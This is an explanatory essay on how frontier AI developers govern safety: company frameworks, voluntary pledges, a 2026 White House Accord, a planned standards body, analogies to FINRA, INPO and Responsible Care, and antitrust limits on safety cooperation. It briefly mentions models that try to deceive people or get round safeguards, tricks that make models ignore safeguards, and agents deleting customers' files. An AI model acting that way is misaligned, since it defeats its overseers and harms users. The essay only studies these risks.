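Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. The frameworks all work in roughly the same way. The company names a dangerous ability, sets a threshold for it, and promises certain safeguards once a model crosses that threshold. But each company chooses its own threshold. The table compares the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons in five developers' 2025 frameworks.

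| Developer | Threshold | What the company promised |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Adequate safeguards before release |
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use such weapons | Closer protection of the weights, and measures to block dangerous requests |
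| Google | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severely to the expected harm | Tighter security, and a review of safeguards before general release |
| Meta | The model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack | A halt to development |
| xAI | The model answers 1 in 20 or more restricted requests | No release until the rate falls |

Suppose a new model can guide a biology graduate through making a known pathogen, and a rival already sells a model that can do the same. OpenAI would count the new model as dangerous because it compares new models with the tools of 2021. Meta might not, because the attack is already possible without the new model. Under a rule like Meta's, each dangerous release makes the next one easier to justify. xAI's limit is based on how often a model refuses, so a model with expert knowledge of pathogens can pass if it refuses reliably.

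Developers' own safety frameworks have influenced what they do. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its framework's threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could have waited for proof before adding the safeguards, which cost money and annoyed some legitimate users.

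Companies have also retreated from their safety commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to stop training more capable models if adequate safeguards were not ready. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone while competitors went ahead. He may be right, but a promise that lasts only until a competitor catches up gives the public little protection in a close race. OpenAI's framework has a similar exception if a rival releases a dangerous model first.

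### The Frontier Model Forum

If no company wants to be careful alone, the obvious remedy is to act together. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum for this purpose in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. McKay reports in *Frontier Model Forum Announces New Executive Director* that the founders appointed Chris Meserole to run it and launched a $10 million fund for independent safety research. For comparison, Anthropic's computing commitments for the year from September 2026 average about $10 million every 75 minutes.

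According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, it is a trade association, classed as a 501(c)(6) under American tax law, and representatives of its member companies make up its operating board. The Forum does not lobby. It counts a model as frontier if the model outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year, so a company can be somewhat behind the leaders and still take part.

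The Frontier Model Forum's members publish shared advice on testing and, since March 2025, have had an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This helps when every member wants to know the same thing, such as a new way of tricking models into ignoring their safeguards. The Forum does not inspect or punish its members. Its founding statement, *Our purpose*, describes it as "one vehicle for cross-organizational discussions and actions", and it has largely kept to that role.

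### Promises to governments

Developers have made firmer promises to governments. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including on outside testing and protecting model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. The average company earned a little over half the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. The average for protecting weights was only 17%. A company that protected its weights well but disclosed nothing about it would score zero, so these figures measure openness as much as conduct.

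Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to define the point at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that point.

About ten of the sixteen had published a framework by the Paris summit or soon after, though xAI's was only a draft. The French developer Mistral was among those that had not. Nothing happened to the companies that missed the deadline, because the signatories had not assigned anyone to check.

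Some breaches were also open to argument. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published its safety report only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had called the March version experimental, which raised the question of whether making it available counted as a release. An independent arbiter could have settled this quickly, but the Seoul commitments did not provide for one.

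*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) independently graded twelve of the frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 52%. Developers could therefore improve a good deal by copying one another, but even the combined framework would have been weak by the standards of those other industries.

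The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that favours much stricter regulation, grades what companies do as well as what they publish. In December 2025 its panel of experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. No company earned more than a D for its plans to prevent an AI catastrophe. Despite the institute's political position, its ranking broadly agrees with those of other graders.

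### How the White House Accord came about

The OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 strengthened calls for common rules. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development, and Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported him.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did not, and replied that every developer already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely. Two weeks later he drafted the document that the others signed.

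*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea for the pledge to a state dinner for China's President Xi Jinping, where Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson. *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (Stan, 2026) reported that Zuckerberg then talked to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and sent round a draft before a White House lunch on 29 September. Huang gathered support among the guests. Two people familiar with the meeting told Politico that he and administration officials also helped shape the text.

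Six executives signed the accord with President Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Huang of Nvidia, and Musk of xAI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, AMD's Lisa Su, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the data company Palantir attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

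### The four layers

The Accord fits on one page. It begins from the principle that every company is responsible for the safety of its own technology, which is the position Zuckerberg had defended against Amodei. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text at length. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
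2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all this and receives the reports.

Banks and other large companies have used layers like these for decades, so that an error has to get past several groups with different loyalties. The external auditor and the board committee go further than the Seoul commitments, which left companies freer to decide how to organise their oversight.

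The Accord is weaker than Seoul in another respect, because it contains no thresholds and no promise to stop. The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a developer installs a filter designed to catch 60% of dangerous requests, and it does so, an auditor could report that the control works perfectly even though 40% of dangerous requests get through. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, made the same criticism, saying that the Accord lets companies "define what counts as safety", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026).

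The board committee may also be less independent than it sounds. Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so he can replace any director who becomes too strict.

The Accord sets no penalty for a breach. AP reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for their "self-policing". Companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Zuckerberg called the Accord "a start", and the signatories agreed to keep meeting to write standards and best practices, so the text could become more demanding. They also accepted that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law over time.

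### The task force and the deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names its leaders as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the force reportedly has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report would be due at the start of February 2027.

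Trump linked the task force to the Accord, but El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* pointed out that nothing the government released in October gave the task force a role in enforcing the pledge. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. He told *The Wall Street Journal* that financial regulators had developed their risk models with the industry, so he may want a closer partnership than the Accord describes.

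The task force has at least given the companies a timetable. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that by 31 December 2026 each signatory would form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce how and when it will introduce its technical controls. Each company promised to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date, according to the statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

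These dates let outsiders check whether a company has kept its word. On 1 January, anyone can ask OpenAI or Meta for the name of its auditor. The quality of the audits will be harder to judge. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies are also due to hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for those auditors to check. That could be useful if the auditors help make the standards stricter, but they would then be judging rules they had helped to write.

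### Hassabis's proposal for a standards body

Instead of each company having its own rules, a common body could write one set for all of them. Hassabis proposed such a body on 14 July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under SEC supervision.

Under his plan, the body would choose benchmarks and a threshold score. Any model above the threshold would count as frontier, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open. Models below it, including most from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Developers would at first submit frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and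 biology, and for attempts to deceive people or get round safeguards.

Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would replace outdated tests, perhaps every quarter. Developers would help design the first tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It could even coordinate a slowdown. The industry would provide most of the funding, because large-scale testing requires expensive staff and a lot of compute.

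The plan would apply only at release, so it would miss models used internally. It is still much stricter than the Accord, because an outside body would set the threshold and run the tests, and a developer that failed would eventually lose access to the American market.

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted his proposed watchdog to start work before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Amodei preferred a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a release from its first day, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). Both men wanted to target a small class of very capable models, but they disagreed about whether government should have the final say from the start.

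### How the plan lost its government supervisor

The White House seemed interested at first. Three days after Hassabis published his proposal, Bloomberg reported that officials were reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recount in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Officials even drafted an executive order.

The draft did not win enough support inside the administration. Zuckerberg's and Huang's public opposition to new rules helped to stall it, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article in the Chinese financial news outlet Wallstreetcn that relays reporting by The Information. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach agreement within the industry before the government took further action.

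OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to launch it without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

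The Authority would set standards for outside testing before release and for reporting safety incidents. It would also define what the companies' existing promises require in practice and certify external auditors, whose independence is a separate problem. The working group has not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. Some members think the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lacks the resources to do all the necessary testing, 李 writes, but nobody has decided how the Center and the Authority would divide the work.

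The companies have considered several people to lead the proposed safety body, including Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies had already approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, while 李 adds that they had not formally contacted everyone on the list.

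In late September the companies hoped to open the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, none of the three is known to have announced a launch. The Authority's enforcement powers were undefined in September (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan AI safety body, The Information reports*).

### Meta's objections

Zuckerberg argues that a common body is unnecessary. Customers will not use agents that ignore their instructions, he wrote, so a developer that neglects safety will fall behind. Developers also face "significant" liability if their models cause harm, according to MyJoyOnline's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely*. He cited Meta's Muse, which the company held back "for several months to focus on safety and security" without asking other developers to wait, as quoted by Mathur (2026) in *Zuckerberg says AI labs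 can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*. He also supports independent evaluators and wants more of them.

The Muse delay is evidence that a company can be careful without an agreement. But Meta was not leading the race at the time, so it risked less by waiting than OpenAI or Anthropic would have. Customers also have little reason to leave a developer whose model harms someone else.

Liability covers some of those cases, but it is slow and limited. Weeks before Zuckerberg's post, Meta had agreed to pay up to $18 billion, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle claims by American states that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. The settlement came many years after the products reached the public. A company also cannot lose more than it is worth. If a developer worth $2 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most a fifth, so the threat of a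 lawsuit would give it only about a fifth of the incentive it should have to prevent such a disaster.

Smaller competitors have a different objection. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them. Three of the companies with the most at stake are setting up the Authority, which under the current plan would write the benchmarks that determine which models need a review. Meta and many open-weight developers would probably escape the first round of reviews, but if their models became capable enough, they could later have to follow standards written by their competitors. Competition law may also limit what the three companies can agree on.

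### FINRA

FINRA, the precedent Hassabis chose, has real power. It writes and enforces rules for brokers, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, licenses individuals and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). It is a private non-profit funded by its members.

American law gives FINRA most of its power. A firm that trades shares for the public generally has to join, and FINRA can fine members or expel them, which puts them out of that business. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules, and members can appeal penalties to the SEC. A federal appeals court tightened this supervision in November 2024, ruling in a case brought by Alpine Securities that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A private body with compulsory powers over its industry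 may therefore need a government supervisor to be lawful.

Still, FINRA and its predecessor inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his Ponzi scheme, the largest in history. Madoff ran the fraud through an investment advisory business, which FINRA argued was outside its authority. He had also been prominent in the predecessor body, so its inspectors were examining someone the industry trusted.

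### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of the accident at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*, because the operators realised that another accident at any one plant could close them all.

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other operators, who know where to look for problems. It watches people work for a couple of weeks and then rates the plant from 1 to 5. INPO keeps its reports confidential so that employees will speak frankly, but it reveals the ratings at a yearly meeting of the industry's chief executives. Most of them dislike hearing in front of their peers that their plant is among the worst.

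A bad rating also costs money. The operators own a mutual insurance company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. A careless operator can also cost all the others money, because federal law requires every operator to contribute, up to well over $100 million for each reactor, if damage from an accident at any plant exceeds that plant's own liability insurance.

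Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a damning letter, and the company's top executives soon left. Executives took INPO's complaints much more seriously once the regulator had closed the plant.

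Emergency shutdowns at a typical American reactor fell from about seven a year in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. INPO probably deserves part of the credit, but the Commission was also tightening its rules during those years, so it is impossible to know exactly how much difference INPO made.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry offers better evidence, because some companies joined its self-regulation scheme and others did not. After a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the industry's reputation collapsed. In 1988 the main American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety. Members had to commit to the codes to stay in the association. But they assessed their own progress, and in the program's first decade the association expelled no one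 for falling short.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They used the toxic emissions reports that federal law requires from large plants, covering thousands of chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it is, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type. This let them examine which companies joined and whether members improved faster than non-members.

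Companies that polluted more than others of their size and type were more likely to join the scheme, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that a scheme without penalties attracts companies that want a better reputation without making improvements. Companies that would have improved anyway gain little from belonging to the same scheme.

Members and non-members may differ in ways that the emissions data do not capture, so Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) used statistical methods to try to correct for this. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. But in a companion study, they found that membership reduced accidents by more than two-thirds.

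One possible explanation for both results is that companies followed the codes where doing so benefited them. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. A voluntary AI scheme might similarly reduce embarrassing failures, such as agents that delete a customer's files, but do much less to reduce dangers to people who are not customers.

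### How the AI schemes compare

The table sets the two AI schemes beside the three older ones.

| Scheme | Can a company stay out? | Who inspects? | Penalties | Public authority behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Not if it trades for the public | FINRA's staff | Fines and expulsion from the business | The SEC, which approves its rules |
| INPO | Hardly, since its insurer requires membership | Teams that include staff from other plants | Higher premiums and embarrassment before peers | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant |
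| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Yes | The company itself | Expulsion, in theory | None that enforced the codes |
| White House Accord | Yes | An auditor that the company hires | None | A task force with no known power to enforce it |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Yes | Undecided | Undecided | None |

The Accord most resembles Responsible Care, with an external auditor added. The auditor is an improvement on self-assessment, but the companies face no penalty for ignoring faults it finds. The Authority could be closer to either end of the table, depending on decisions its founders have yet to announce.

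The Authority's most obvious weakness is its membership. Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the Accord but are not among the Authority's founders, and a company outside it could release a model while the members wait for test results. FINRA solved this problem by law and INPO largely through insurance. The Authority could try to copy INPO by persuading insurers, cloud providers or large customers to require membership. Microsoft and Amazon would be natural partners because they resell many developers' models, but neither has signed even the Accord.

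Penalties would have to be far larger than FINRA's. A fine deters a company only if

fine × chance of being caught > gain from cheating

Suppose a developer can gain 5% of a month's revenue by skipping the agreed tests and releasing early. At Anthropic's annualised revenue of $81 billion, that is about $340 million. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the fine must exceed $680 million to deter this. FINRA's largest fine so far, on the trading app Robinhood in 2021, was $57 million. No company would volunteer to pay twelve times as much to a private body that it could leave. The Authority would therefore need a penalty it can impose without the company's cooperation, such as publishing the breach or withdrawing a certificate that customers and insurers require.

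The small number of developers makes it harder for the Authority to be independent. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, most of which could individually leave without much effect on its budget. If three developers paid equal shares of the Authority's costs, any one of them could cut its income by a third by leaving. Its inspectors would know this when they decided whether to fail a model. The founders could reduce this pressure by paying several years' funding into a trust in advance, but only if they were willing to give up that influence.

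INPO also had few members and managed to be strict with them. But in the 1980s most American utilities had local monopolies and, unlike AI developers, did not compete for customers. An operator could show another utility's engineers around its plant without losing business. If Anthropic had a serious accident, the public's reaction might hurt OpenAI, but OpenAI might also win Anthropic's customers. One AI developer's failure threatens the others only when it is bad enough to frighten people away from the whole technology or lead to new laws for all developers.

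The Authority may still be useful where developers have little reason to cheat. If they all report incidents in the same format, each can learn from the others' failures, and none gains much by using a different one. Shared tests and qualifications for auditors would save every member money. Developers would have more reason to break a rule that makes them wait 30 days before releasing a model that is ready to sell.

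Hassabis originally proposed making the tests a legal condition of selling a frontier model in the United States, which would address both cheating by participants and developers who don't take part. The three companies can write the tests themselves and could start next month, but only a government can impose that condition on Meta, xAI and the developers in China.

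## Does competition law allow developers to agree on safety?

American competition law lets developers share warnings, test one another's models and write common tests. It probably does not let them agree to slow down, even for good reasons. The planned Standards Authority might want to write a shared rule on when a model is safe enough to release, which would be legally riskier than common tests but less risky than an agreement to slow down.

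### Agreements under the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, that would ban most contracts, since a factory that promises its whole output to one buyer cannot sell to another. The Supreme Court therefore reads it to forbid only unreasonable restraints, which courts identify in two ways.

Some agreements between competitors are illegal "per se", which means a court does not consider whether anyone paid more or whether the companies meant well. These include agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or produce less. Managers who take part can go to prison for up to ten years.

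Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or lowering quality. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, as when two drug makers develop a medicine that neither could have made alone. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm. Plaintiffs usually lose under the rule of reason, so the court's choice of method often decides the case.

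Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements, so a developer that decides alone can pause its own training for as long as it likes, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both done. Companies that break the law by acting together owe private plaintiffs three times their losses, and any one of the companies may have to pay the whole sum.

### Safety as a defence

The leading case on safety is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had forbidden its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, dangerous work. The Supreme Court declined to consider whether this was true. It held that the rule of reason "does not support a defense based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". Many other products can also be deadly, including cars, drugs and aircraft parts,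 so the Court thought that an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the Sherman Act.

The argument for a joint AI slowdown is that competition pushes developers to skip precautions, so they should compete less. Game theory gives some reasons to believe this, but the argument is very similar to the one the engineers made. After the 1978 decision, a court would probably refuse to consider it, so developers would have to take it to Congress.

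A group of Washington lawyers who defended poor clients at the city's expense together refused new cases until the city raised their fees. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal per se, despite the lawyers' worthy motives and even if better pay might have led to better legal defence.

Developers can still defend a safety agreement by showing that it improves competition. A shared safety test helps customers compare models, and people may buy more of a product they trust. This defence works best for everyday faults and is much weaker for catastrophes, because most victims of a catastrophe would not be customers.

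### Standards that shut out a competitor

Companies can also use a safety standard to keep a competitor's product off the market. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many American states and cities turn into law. In 1980 it was due to vote on allowing plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Steel companies stood to lose sales of steel pipes, so they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

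In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that steel companies were not immune from an antitrust claim by a maker of plastic pipe, even though they had not broken the standards association's rules. The Court accepted that private standards can benefit buyers, but only if the process has safeguards against members who want to restrict competition.

Suppose three developers with closed models adopt a standard requiring every developer to be able to cut off an abusive user. No open-weight model could meet it. The rule might be sensible for a model that can design pathogens, but for one that mostly writes marketing emails, it would look more like the steel companies' vote. To defend the standard, the developers would need evidence of the danger and a process in which open-weight developers had a real say.

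The legal risk grows if other companies refuse to deal with anyone who lacks a certificate. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a gas industry association had unfairly denied its burner a seal of approval and that utilities would not supply gas to burners without one. The Supreme Court allowed the claim to proceed. A standards body that persuaded cloud providers to cut off uncertified developers could face a similar lawsuit.

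### Six kinds of agreement

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists forms of cooperation, from sharing incident reports to pausing development when a model crosses a danger threshold. The table ranks six agreements by legal risk. The ratings are estimates based on older cases in other industries.

| Agreement | What each developer still decides alone | Antitrust risk |
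|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat data, such as a new way round safeguards | How to respond | Low |
| Joint testing | What to do about the results | Low, if commercial plans stay secret |
| Common test methods | Which result is good enough | Low to moderate |
| Shared release thresholds | How to meet the threshold, and how soon | Moderate to high |
| Limits on training compute | How to use the permitted compute | High |
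| A joint slowdown | Very little about the pace of improvement | Very high, and possibly illegal per se |

Further down the table, the group makes more of the decisions that competitors normally make for themselves. A developer that receives a warning about fraudulent accounts can still release any model it wants, but one that accepts a limit on compute has promised not to build the best product it can, so its customers may get a worse model.

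In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models and published the findings. Testing unreleased models would be riskier under competition law, because the testers might learn when a competitor planned to launch and what its model could do.

The wording of a release threshold also matters, because a court is more likely to treat a safety requirement as a product standard and a fixed release date as a restriction on output. Suppose developers agree not to release a model until it blocks 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. A company that meets this requirement sooner can release its model sooner, so it still gains by working faster and better than its competitors. If the developers instead agree to release nothing before 1 March, none of them gains by finishing early.

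The law firm Holland & Knight warns that courts could see an agreement on the pace of development as an output restriction. The firm suggests that it would be safer for developers to invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable. That would avoid most of the legal risk but leave developers racing largely as before.

Monitoring and retaliation would make an agreement to slow development work, but they would also make it look more like a price cartel. An independent inspector could collect data on training runs and report only whether each company had complied. This would keep commercial secrets from spreading, but it would not make an unlawful agreement lawful.

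In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers and their trade association of conspiring to delay pollution controls, partly by agreeing on when to introduce them. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. The carmakers had allegedly held back a technology that protected the public, whereas AI developers would be holding back one that might endanger it. But AI developers would also be competitors deciding together how soon customers could buy a better product.

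### What protection already exists

Sharing threat data has the clearest protection. In a 2014 policy statement, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to an analysis published by Mondaq, the statement covers technical details such as attack signatures. It does not settle whether companies may coordinate their models' capabilities or release timing.

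For other plans, a company can ask the Justice Department for a business-review letter. The company describes what it wants to do, and the department states whether it currently intends to object. In 2000, for example, it did not object to the Electric Power Research Institute's plan for energy companies to exchange information on cyber threats. The FTC can issue similar advisory opinions. A favourable letter covers only the plan the company described. It may persuade a judge, but it does not stop customers or states from suing.

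The National Cooperative Research and Production Act is one of two statutes that reduce the danger from lawsuits. It requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government in time, anyone who sues successfully recovers only the actual loss instead of three times that amount. But the Act generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict what members research on their own, so an agreement to slow down research would not qualify.

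The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives similar protection to standards bodies that are open, balance different interests and allow appeals. The Act protects the bodies themselves but not the companies that take part in them. A body run by three developers might not be balanced enough to qualify.

Until December 2024, developers also had general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which the FTC and the Justice Department issued in 2000 and then withdrew without a replacement. In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidelines should contain, according to Winston & Strawn's *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026). They were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and no final version is known to have appeared by early December.

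The old guidelines would not have helped the leading developers much. Under them, the agencies would normally not challenge a collaboration if its members together held no more than 20% of the market, but Anthropic and OpenAI alone receive more than a third of what customers outside China spend on generative AI.

Informal government approval is not a defence either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies said that officials had known about their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court said that even tacit approval would not have given them immunity. The companies that signed the White House Accord therefore can't assume that antitrust law permits whatever they agree at their meetings.

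Formal government approval can give companies a defence against antitrust claims. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies when national defence is at risk, and gives participants this defence. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. The government must supervise such an agreement, and the attorney general must find that a less anticompetitive one could not achieve its purpose. A president who wanted an AI slowdown might be able to use this power, though Congress did not design it for that.

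### Amodei's request for a waiver

Anthropic asked for official guidance on safety cooperation as early as 2024. Amodei went further in his essay of 12 September 2026, proposing a plan with three steps, according to Holland & Knight. First, developers would let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Then developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, perhaps including limits on compute and on using AI to improve AI. Finally, governments would negotiate a global arrangement.

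Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, so it needed no agreement with competitors. For the second step, Amodei wanted the government to mediate or to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

OpenAI disagreed about the waiver. Altman said developers did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Three days after the essay, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. NDTV Profit reported that he compared these talks to airlines helping one another with safety.

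Lehane and Amodei could both be right, because they were talking about different agreements. Companies can exchange information about dangerous failures without a waiver, but they very probably need one to agree on how much compute each may use.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded the same day as Lehane. According to The Indian Express, he gave his personal view that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the two together could protect them from new competitors. His opinion matters because his agency enforces competition law and he helps lead the White House task force on AI.

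The Justice Department was more encouraging. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, suggested that existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. He also mentioned the 2014 statement on cybersecurity. The department was reportedly considering new guidance.

Former enforcers also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, pointed out that existing laws cover dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, her counterpart at the Justice Department, said that companies can make their products safe without coordinating and that the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. However, Kanter's answer does not address a developer's fear that a competitor's model will be unsafe even if its own is safe.

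In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One panellist warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that, after *Professional Engineers*, agencies or courts could weigh safety against competition at all.

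Felstead argues for clearer rules because fear of prosecution can deter useful cooperation, even when that cooperation is lawful. That fear did not stop the Frontier Model Forum's members from sharing information, or OpenAI and Anthropic from testing each other's models. It probably matters more for shared thresholds and limits on development, where the law is uncertain or unfavorable.

### The slowdown lawsuit

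On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's company, which makes the Grok models) in a federal court in California. They claim the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent subscribers across the United States.

The plaintiffs' main evidence is public and consists of Amodei's essay and the same-day endorsements. They also say coordination began earlier, citing a July statement signed by senior AI employees, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. This is essentially the rule from *Professional Engineers*.

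The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961, even when the lobbyists want a law that would hurt their competitors.

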